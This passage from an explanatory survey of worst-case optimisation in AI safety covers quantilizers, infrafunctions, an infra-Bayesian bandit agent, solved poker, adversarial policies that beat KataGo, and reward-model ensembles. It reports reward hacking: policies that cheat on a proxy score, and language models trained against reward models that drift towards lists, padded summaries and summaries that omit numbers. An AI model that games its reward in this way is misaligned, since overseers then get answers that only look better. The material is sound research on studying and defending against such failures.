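Small differences in actions can lead to very different states, so some researchers penalise differences in how often policies visit each state. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward, assuming the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the base policy. In its tests, penalising differences in visited states gave higher true reward than the standard penalty on differences in actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this by optimising for the worst case over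 true rewards that correlate with the proxy.

More recent work shows that there may be no suitable penalty weight λ. Suppose a safe base policy earns a measured reward of 10, the intended policy earns 14 at distance 2 from it, and a cheating policy earns 20 at distance 3. The intended policy beats the base policy only if λ is below 2, and beats the cheating policy only if λ is above 6. With a weak penalty, the cheating policy scores highest, and with a strong one, the base policy does. If the cheating policy were at distance 6, any λ between 1.5 and 2 would work.

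*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for such a weight in four small simulated worlds, with ten training runs in each. With one type of policy, a suitable weight existed in every run in one world and in no run in the other three. With another type, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on the world and the divergence. The results show that distance from safe behaviour need not separate cheating from real improvement. Similarly, a limit on distance helps only if the designer also knows how wrong the score can be at that distance (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

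### Infrafunctions

Like Bob in the bet against Omega, an agent with an ordinary utility function never has a positive reason to choose at random, so a system that can rewrite itself would gain by replacing the quantilizer's draw with a definite choice. Appel, writing as Diffractor, addresses this problem in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023). An infrafunction is a closed convex set of utility functions, and the agent values each distribution over actions by the utility function in the set that gives it the lowest expected value. (The set also contains every function that is at least as high everywhere as one of its members, which does not change the minimum.)

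Randomising can be strictly better when an agent judges options by their worst-case expected value across several utility functions. If one utility function gives action A 10 and action B 0, and another does the reverse, each action has a worst-case value of 0, but tossing a fair coin between them has a worst-case expected value of 5.

Quantilization corresponds to the set of all utility functions *V* whose average absolute difference from *U* under the base policy is at most ε. This is the earlier problem with ε in place of *k*. Appel generalises it by limiting

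(average of |*U* − *V*|<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup> ≤ ε,

with the average again taken under the base policy. The best distribution is then proportional to γ(*a*) × max(*U*(*a*) − *b*, 0)<sup>*p*−1</sup> for some threshold *b*. At *p* = 1, this is a quantilizer. At *p* = 2, an action that exceeds the threshold by three times as much gets three times the boost. As *p* grows without limit, the agent approaches a maximiser over everything the base policy might do.

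A higher *p* allows more optimisation because it requires stronger assumptions about the errors. An error of 1,000 on an action with base probability one in a million has size 0.001 at *p* = 1, size 1 at *p* = 2 and size 1,000 in the limit. A designer who sets ε = 0.01 therefore allows for that error only at *p* = 1. The worst-case loss at *p* = 2 is ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, and this connects infrafunctions with chi-squared penalties.

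*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses a graded version, in which an adversary can change the distribution of possible rewards but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. The robust value is −β log E[e<sup>−*r*/β</sup>], where *r* is the uncertain reward and a smaller β gives the adversary more freedom. If an answer has reward 1 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01, its average reward is 0.89, while its robust value is 0.80 at β = 10 and −5.4 at β = 1.

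Appel also proves that an agent can update an infrafunction so that the agent never expects to gain by switching to another goal. As with a-measures, the update stores what each utility function has gained in branches that the agent has ruled out. This partly answers an objection in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

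A reader of Appel's post objected that the assumed bound on errors hides most of the difficulty. If the bound holds, plans to build a dangerous optimiser must already be very rare under the base policy, so an ordinary quantilizer would avoid them too. But if the base policy is a crude distribution over possible plans, "build an optimiser" may make up most of the top fraction. The reader also noted that defining the set over whole histories may lead the agent to try to stop people from doing anything that leads to unfamiliar situations.

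### Finding a base policy worth trusting

*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected cost. Testing can require many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a base policy causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in 1,000 independent trials, a designer needs about 3,000 trials without one. For the same limit to hold after quantilizing with *q* = 0.01, the base policy's rate must be below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe to show. The tests must also resemble later use, and a catastrophe during testing does real harm unless the designer has contained it.

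Strict limits also exclude useful discoveries. If the base policy would find a brilliant solution once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation and aim for "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible. A designer can raise this limit by improving the base policy, for instance by giving the trusted person more time and better tools, but then has to check the improved policy for hidden costs.

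## Testing worst-case rules in experiments

A worst-case rule guarantees the agent a minimum expected utility, as long as the counterpart's behavior stays within the set the designer specified. Experiments can show whether the guarantee holds in a built agent and how much reward the agent gives up for it. Researchers have run such tests on small bandit problems, poker and Go programs, and the reward models used to train language models.

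### The first infra-Bayesian learning agent

In a May 2026 workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Manish Aryal and colleagues present what they say is the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent stores its beliefs as a short list of a-measures. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, follows the best one, and updates the list. It handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which actions don't affect later steps. As a check, the team gave it a single a-measure with the same hypotheses and prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically in four two-armed bandits.

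The interval bandit tests the agent without giving it exact probabilities. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A mechanism the agent knows nothing about resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls arm 2 because its worst-case expected reward is 0.4 per step, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. It loses at most 0.3 per step relative to the better arm, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 is better can lose 0.5 per step, when arm 1 is at 0.3 and arm 2 at 0.8.

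Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull arm 2. Almost any sensible rule would select it, because arm 2's range is arm 1's range moved up by 0.1. Hurwicz's rule, for instance, selects arm 2 at every level of optimism. Ranges of different widths would distinguish the rules. If arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and arm 2 with one between 0.4 and 0.6, the Bayesian would pull arm 1, which has the higher expected probability (0.6 against 0.5), while maximin would still select arm 2.

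The agent never learns in this bandit and stays with arm 2 no matter how often arm 1 gives a higher reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive in order to lower its rewards later. A robust-bandit learner with more hypotheses could try arm 1 and switch back if the rewards fell, but this agent has no hypothesis under which arm 1 is reliably better.

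The team also ran Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs as in the earlier table. The predictor read the agent's probability of taking one box, and its accuracy varied between runs from 0.5 to 1. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above the 0.55 threshold calculated earlier, and both boxes when it was below. Because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, the runs confirm that the software computes the right values but don't test how the agent would act if it didn't know the predictor's accuracy.

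### The trap bandit and its comparison priors

In the trap bandit, the agent does learn. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but none over whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents have a prior over both. Greedy agents pull the arm with the highest expected reward, while agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random according to its weight and act as if it were true.

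| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
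| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull then lowers expected reward by 10 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once in its median run. It cannot avoid such pulls altogether, because it has to find out which arm gives more reward before it knows which one to avoid. It therefore still has a catastrophe rate of 4%, despite its caution.

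The comparison depends heavily on the Bayesian's prior. When 99% of worlds are risky, a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior matches the infra-Bayesian agent in every column, while one that starts 99% sure the world is safe does far worse. Aryal and colleagues tested no prior between these extremes. On the figures above, a Bayesian that gives risky worlds probability *r* values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10*r* and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the higher-reward arm whenever *r* is above 0.04. A Bayesian that gave safe and risky worlds equal probability would therefore have been just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The paper's title claims more than this experiment supports. The infra-Bayesian agent outperforms a Bayesian that is confidently wrong, and its advantage is that nobody had to choose a prior for it.

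Both agents also knew that risky worlds were possible and how bad a catastrophe would be. Even the bad prior gave the truth some probability, and a single catastrophe was enough to reveal it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the situation that motivates infra-Bayesianism, in which the truth is missing from the Bayesian's hypotheses.

In mostly safe worlds, caution led the infra-Bayesian agent to pull the worse arm nearly every time. It lost 0.4 per pull, for a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. These medians don't reflect rare catastrophes, which the Bayesian had in about 1.5% of runs. At a loss of 1,000 each, they add about 15 to its average loss, which is still lower than the infra-Bayesian agent's.

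Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of steps. In a safe world, it would reach about 4,000 after 10,000 pulls. This is consistent with the √*T* bounds for robust bandits, which measure regret against the floor. The agent in the interval bandit has no regret against its floor of 0.4. Work on problems with several steps was already under way when the paper appeared. None of the published tests includes an opponent that learns to beat the agent.

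### Poker with an exact worst case

Poker programs have faced such opponents for decades. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises (*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*). The game has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and at each one a player must act without seeing the opponent's cards.

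The strategy approximates a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, so its average payoff is at least the value of the game against any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below that value against the opponent that does best against it.

Bowling and colleagues used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, records at each decision point how much better each action would have done, and shifts towards the actions it should have taken more often. To see why this can produce a floor, let *u* be the first player's average payoff over many games, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the two players' average strategies. Suppose neither player could have gained more than ε per game in hindsight by using one fixed strategy throughout. For the second player, this means that no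 reply to *x̄* would have held the first player below *u* − ε. For the first player, it means that *u* is at least the best payoff available against *ȳ*, minus ε. That best payoff is never below the value of the game, *v*, so

min<sub>*y*</sub> *U*(*x̄*, *y*) ≥ *u* − ε ≥ *v* − 2ε.

Low hindsight regret guarantees little in games where both sides could gain, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed. Here it guarantees a minimum result because the game is zero-sum and both players have low regret.

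The team relied on measurement as well as this argument. They found that the program's latest strategy was less exploitable than its average one, and adopted the latest. They measured the latest strategy's exploitability by computing the best possible reply to it over the entire game, using a method that researchers had developed only a few years earlier. The main calculation took 200 computers 68.5 days.

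The final exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. Bowling and colleagues compare this with a lifetime of play, which they take to be 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. A perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over that lifetime, but would still finish behind more than one time in twenty because of luck.

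An extended version of the paper, *Heads Up Limit Poker Is Solved* (2017), shows that ordinary matches are a poor guide to a program's worst-case performance. It compares the 2014 program, which it calls Cepheus, with earlier ones, measuring losses in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to its worst opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
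| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The poker program Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008, although an ideal opponent could have won 235 per game against it. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, so it would have looked like an improvement from match results alone, but it was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed a more detailed model but removed the theoretical guarantee.

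The same table shows how much a strategy can forgo by guaranteeing a minimum result. Cepheus won 27 per game from Hyperborean 2007, about 9% of what the best reply would have won, because an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to an opponent's weaknesses. Even so, people who played it on a public website lost an average of 170 per game over more than 3.5 million games, and the strongest fifth of regular players lost 87.

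The guarantee holds because the rules of poker limit what an opponent can do, and the team computed the worst case over every strategy those rules allow, however clever. The figure of 0.986 does not apply to an opponent who can see the program's cards, because that would be a different game.

### Go and the limits of self-play

Go is also a two-player zero-sum game with fixed rules and no hidden information, but it has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, so nobody can compute a best reply exactly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the following experiments began, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

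Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, so one might expect KataGo, a strong Go program trained by self-play, to perform well even in the worst case. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query the copy's network but had no access to its weights.

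The first opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training this opponent took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from ending games too early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games against it. Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the patched version, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It exploited a different weakness, in how KataGo judges large ring-shaped groups of stones. Like the first opponent, it loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

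One opponent wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's worst-case chance of winning at that setting is at most 2.7%, however well it does against other opponents. A designer would not have learned of this weakness from KataGo's own estimates. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive capture.

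One member of the team, an expert player, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the opponent's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other people have since used the strategy against several other strong programs.

### Defences that stop only known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness. The first, which the program's developer had already begun, was to include positions from known attacks in KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and retrained the defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was the cause.

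| Defence | Earlier attackers win | A newly trained attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 0% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | a few percent | 81% at 512 visits |
| Different network design | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Training the new attacker took about 6% of the defender's computation in the first row and less than 5% in the second. When KataGo's developer added the latest attacks to the training positions, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Most of the successful attackers still used ring-shaped groups. The variations look minor to human players, who can easily defend against all of them, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next.

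The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. But the last attacker in the series, trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the defender, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack but hard to defend against an attacker that trains after the defence is finished.

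Enlarging the coin forecaster's prior failed for the same reason. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so training against a much larger collection of attacks would first require a way to generate them with less computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including defenders that keep learning while attackers probe them and methods that approximate an equilibrium, such as those used by the strongest programs for the board game Stratego. Their experiments, from mid-2024, did not test these alternatives.

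### Taking the lowest of several learned scores

Developers who train a language model from human feedback usually start with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training can turn the language model into a counterpart that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

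A worst-case remedy is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. This is maximin over a finite set of utility functions. It is more pessimistic than Appel's infrafunctions, which take the lowest value only after averaging over the agent's possible actions. The coin toss between A and B, which had a value of 5 under an infrafunction, has a value of 0 here because the lowest score is taken for each answer separately, so the agent gains nothing by hedging.

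Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this rule with two others. One averages the scores, and the other takes the average and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
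|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 from all five | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bad, fools four models | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Bad, fools all five | 2 from all five | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging ranks both bad answers above the sound one. The other two rules reject the bad answer that fools four models, but no rule based only on the scores can reject the one that fools all five.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the training data for five smaller reward models and later graded the results. To imitate disagreement among people, they reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the five smaller models' scores to select one. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. All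 three rules produced better final answers than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the lowest-score rule reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the quality of the answers. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

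### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained reward models to score summaries of online posts, helpfulness in conversation, and the faithfulness of news summaries to their sources. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times with different random seeds, producing 25 reward models.

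All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. They disagreed much more about answers produced by an optimised language model, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better. On the post-summarising task, the summary that such an ensemble chose from a set of candidates beat the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may share the smaller models' errors. Using a separate language model as the judge showed more overoptimisation.

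Eisenstein and colleagues also tried taking the lowest score, but it did worse overall than averaging and other rules. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on one task. Differences between the rules were generally small compared with the benefit of using more varied models.

Several kinds of exploitation survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them:

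- Helpful answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data had this format, compared with roughly half after training.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post doubled too.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong.

Some of these preferences were only faint in the data. People slightly preferred longer summaries, for example, and optimisation turned that into a large effect. On outputs very different from the training data, all the reward models extended the same trend, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

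Errors shared between reward models matter a great deal under heavy optimisation, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a bad answer fools each of five reward models independently with probability 0.1. It fools all five with probability 0.00001, so the expected number that do so among 12,500 bad answers is about 0.1. If a shared bias instead lets one bad answer in a thousand fool all five, about 12 will, and one is enough for the optimiser to exploit. Adding more models with the same bias does not reduce the 12.

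This may also partly explain why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned their five reward models from the same pretrained network, so the models probably shared errors too. But their judge was another reward model, whose preferences may be easier to learn than people's. Random label noise also creates the kind of error that combining several models can correct.

Later work has concentrated on reducing the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single network with three separate output layers performed about as well as three full reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (December 2025), other researchers found that small sets of separate weights inside a shared network protect better than separate output layers alone. The same paper describes designs that route each answer to specialised parts of a network,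 which are usually more demanding to run. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that it also leaves the models with more errors in common.

### What the floor depended on

In poker, the designers knew every strategy the opponent could use and computed the worst one. The rules of Go are just as definite, but it has too many strategies for anyone to find the worst opponent. Self-play was used instead, and it missed opponents that could beat the program despite being weak in every other respect. With reward models, finding the lowest of five scores is easy, but human judgement lay outside the range the five models covered. The experimenters drew the bandit agent's worlds from the set they had given it, so it had neither problem.

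A failed attack proves less than an exact calculation of the best reply. When Bowling and colleagues computed the best reply to their poker strategy, they showed that no opponent could win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game on average. A failed attack on a Go program shows only that one training run found no weakness. The defender that had survived nine rounds of attacks lost four games in five to the next attacker, even with enough search to play at a superhuman level.

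More computation improves the search for the worst case, but it cannot add a possibility that the designer left out, such as a preference that none of the reward models learned. Restricting what the counterpart can do helps with both problems because it leaves fewer possibilities to describe and search. Poker's rules already set such limits, but a designer who deploys an agent outside a game has to impose and enforce them.

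## Judging a claimed guarantee

A designer can prove a worst-case guarantee correctly and still build an unsafe agent, because the proof takes the set of possibilities considered, the utility function and the computation as given. Anyone relying on the guarantee has to check all three against the system that will actually run.

### Whether the set contains the real counterpart

Suppose an agent negotiates with a counterpart by exchanging text messages, and its designer proves that the agent's payoff will never fall below 0, whatever messages arrive. The proof covers the set of all probability distributions over message sequences. But the two programs also share a disk. The counterpart edits the file in which the agent records agreed prices, and the agent then follows its rule and signs a contract that loses 50.

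A guarantee that covers only a set of possible messages does not cover the counterpart's other actions, such as persuading the person who can change the agent's settings or working out a secret from how long the agent takes to reply. Widening the set of messages does not protect against these. A better check is to list everything that can change the agent's behaviour, including its memory, clock and operators, and ask of each item whether the proof still holds if the counterpart controls it. If it does not, something outside the proof, such as separate hardware, has to prevent the counterpart from controlling that item.

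### Whether the floor is high enough

The option with the best worst case may still be terrible. Suppose a water company compares two ways of handing its pumps over to a more capable system, with worst-case values of −40 and −60. Under maximin, the company picks the first, even though keeping the present operators, an option it left out of the comparison, is worth 0. A claim that a policy is "worst-case optimal" therefore needs to include the policy's worst-case value and a comparison with not using the agent at all.

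A regret bound can be small even when the floor is low, because it gives only the distance from the floor. If the floor is 0.1 per round and average regret is at most 0.01, the agent is guaranteed an average of 0.09 per round.

A very bad possibility can also distort the choice. Suppose an agent cannot rule out that a meteor will strike tomorrow. Working on a long project is worth 100 if no meteor comes and 0 if one does, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 5 either way. Maximin over every probability of a strike recommends saying goodbye, and recommends it again the next day if the agent still cannot rule out a strike.

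As with Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, an upper bound on the probability solves the problem, and an infra-Bayesian agent need not be sure of the bound. If the agent gives weight *w* to a hypothesis that caps the chance of a strike at 0.01 and the remaining weight to complete ignorance, it works on the project once 99*w* exceeds 5, so *w* need only be slightly above 0.05. Astronomy can justify that much confidence about meteors, but evidence about a counterpart that behaves well until the stakes are high is much harder to get.

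### Whether the utility function registers the harm

Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers on time, and its designer proves that it will deliver at least 90 out of 100 on time whatever strangers do. One day a burglar follows the robot through a locked door, and the robot still delivers 95 parcels on time. The guarantee holds, and the burglary does not affect the robot's utility.

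The designer could add a penalty for letting people through the door, but the robot may never see the burglar behind it. In standard reinforcement learning, utility depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so if those are the same with and without the burglar, the utility is the same too. Kosoy raised this limitation with Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), with the example of someone who cares about another person's suffering without seeing that person.

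### What an average permits

Suppose a learner's regret against the floor is at most 10√*T* over *T* rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rounds | Largest expected total loss | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

Over 100 rounds the bound guarantees nothing, because no learner could lose more than 100. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000, so the bound permits a total loss of 10,000. The agent could then earn nothing in 10,000 rounds if the floor is 1, or in 20,000 rounds if the floor is 0.5. The permitted loss averages only 1% of the reward range per round, but the bound allows all the bad rounds to come in succession, or on the days when the agent's work matters most.

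Now suppose that one outcome is worth −1000, so the rewards run from −1000 to 1 and span 1,001 instead of 1. If the designer rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, applies the same learner and converts the result back, the bound becomes 10,010√*T*. Over a million rounds, it permits a total loss of 10,010,000, or about 10 per round. With a floor of 1, each −1000 outcome falls 1,001 short, so the bound permits 10,000 of these outcomes, the same as the number of fully lost rounds it permitted before.

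Bringing the average back down to 0.01 would take about 10<sup>12</sup> rounds, a million times as many as before, and the bound would still allow about ten million disasters. Because 10√*T* is larger than one full loss for every *T*, a bound of this form cannot rule out even one disaster. If the disaster is permanent, the learner has entered a trap and the bound does not apply.

The bound that Kosoy and Pathak prove for their efficient learner also grows with the range of rewards. Their definition of efficiency lets the running time grow with the range itself, not just with the number of digits needed to write it down. A learner may therefore count as efficient and still become much slower when the designer adds a very large loss.

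A designer who cannot tolerate one disaster needs a bound on the probability that it ever happens, of the kind Cohen and Hutter proved.

### Whether the system can compute the rule

A proof about exact maximin does not cover a program that approximates it, unless the proof accounts for the approximation error. A search that misses the worst case always overstates the policy's floor, as happened with the Go programs. Suppose a policy is worth 5 against all but one of 2<sup>20</sup> possible counterpart strategies, and −100 against the other one. A program that checks 1,000 strategies at random has about a 99.9% chance of missing the bad one and reporting a floor of 5, when the true floor is −100.

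Replacing the set with a larger one that is easier to handle gives a floor at or below the true one. For example, a program might enclose an awkwardly shaped set in a box and find the worst point of the box. If the policy's true floor is −5 and the program reports −8, the policy is still guaranteed at least −8. A reader should therefore ask whether a reported floor comes from a search for bad cases or from a proof that nothing lower exists.

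Small errors also add up. If the program misjudges its best action by 0.01 in every round, it may lose 10,000 over a million rounds, as much as the whole regret bound allowed.

### How strong the infra-Bayesian guarantees are

In February 2023, David Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and a technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which examines what infra-Bayesian agents can be proved to learn. In the companion, Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees available at the time were "pretty weak", although the theory might plausibly bring the problem closer to a solution.

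As the combination lock example showed, a learner can have no regret simply because its floor is 0. Infra-Bayesianism is useful only if some hypothesis is true, gives a good floor and is simple enough to learn. Its defenders assume that such partial models usually exist. This seems reasonable for a robot's grip or the flow of traffic, but it is less reasonable for a counterpart that can choose which regularities to keep and for how long.

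Kosoy argues that a modest guarantee is worth accepting because a Bayesian with a misspecified prior may have none. She told Filan that, in her example of a partly understood string of bits, a Bayesian's errors about the bits that fit no hypothesis can prevent it from learning even the rule for the other bits.

Matolcsi also said the bandit results were internal to the theory and did not solve a problem from outside it. Kosoy agreed that bandits were very simplistic models but replied that they might be necessary steps towards stronger bounds. She added that infra-Bayesianism was always meant to be an ingredient in a mathematical theory of agents, so progress on that theory is already progress on an outside problem. The √*T* bounds described earlier appeared after this exchange and address part of the complaint about weakness, but only for bandits and for problems where the agent can list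 every state.

Going further requires a class of hypotheses rich enough to describe the world and small enough for an agent to learn in practice. Kosoy suspects that such a class exists, because deep learning solves so many different tasks with fairly simple algorithms. This evidence is indirect, since networks that perform well on average may still perform very badly in the worst case.

Another disagreement is about which systems the theory describes. Matolcsi could easily imagine that the first AI systems able to threaten the world would not be very coherent agents. Kosoy guessed that treating real systems as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents would still give useful insights. The disagreement matters more to someone predicting what trained systems will do than to a designer who builds the rule into an agent.

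### An agent that looks for itself in the universe

The edited price file and the unseen burglar both violate the assumption that an agent and its environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations. Researchers call this separation a Cartesian boundary. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), propose a theory of agents that does not assume this boundary.

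The boundary also distorts what an agent finds simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that one of the constants of nature changes once all the pixels are black. An agent that describes the world through its camera can state this hypothesis in a few words, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it appreciable weight. A physicist would dismiss it, because the laws of nature would have to depend on one particular camera.

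A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside. The agent has to connect that description with what it sees. It knows its own source code, so it looks for places in the described universe where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there.

To decide whether a program is running, the agent compares what the universe would look like if the program gave different outputs. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will enter a red room. It imagines that its own program, given the input "red room", outputs "lift the left hand", and then that it outputs "lift the right hand". If the universe would look completely different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see the red room. If it would look the same, the agent has no evidence that its program runs on that input. If the two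 distributions over possible universes partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program runs.

The bridge transform extracts this information. It starts with a belief about pairs, each made up of a physical history and a list of the outputs of all relevant programs. It adds a set α of all the output lists that the physical history leaves open. For example, if somebody has worked out 7 × 9 on a reliable calculator, every list in α gives the answer 63, and the calculation counts as having run. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, α also contains lists with other answers.

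A physicalist agent's utility depends on which programs run and what they output, so it can care about someone it never observes if that person's mental life counts as a program. The agent treats a thing and an accurate simulation of it as the same, and it ignores how many identical copies exist. Kosoy defends ignoring the number of copies by asking whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that performs every step twice to catch errors, runs more copies of a program. Readers who reject this view of minds have a reason to reject the theory's utility functions.

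A theory that removes the boundary still makes some assumptions about the counterpart. An agent that suspects its memories are false cannot learn from them, so Kosoy and Appel have the agent take responsibility only for decisions that follow an unbroken sequence of its own earlier observations and actions. A similar condition requires that any external computer the agent consults has returned correct results. When Kosoy spoke to Filan, she and Appel had not proved any bounds on loss, but expected simple ones to follow. Such bounds would not protect an agent whose counterpart had planted false memories, because the theory excludes those cases by definition.

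### The monotonicity problem

The original physicalist theory has a consequence that Kosoy herself calls its weirdest and most controversial feature. The agent can prefer that a program runs, but it can never prefer that a program does not run. This is the monotonicity principle, and it follows in four steps:

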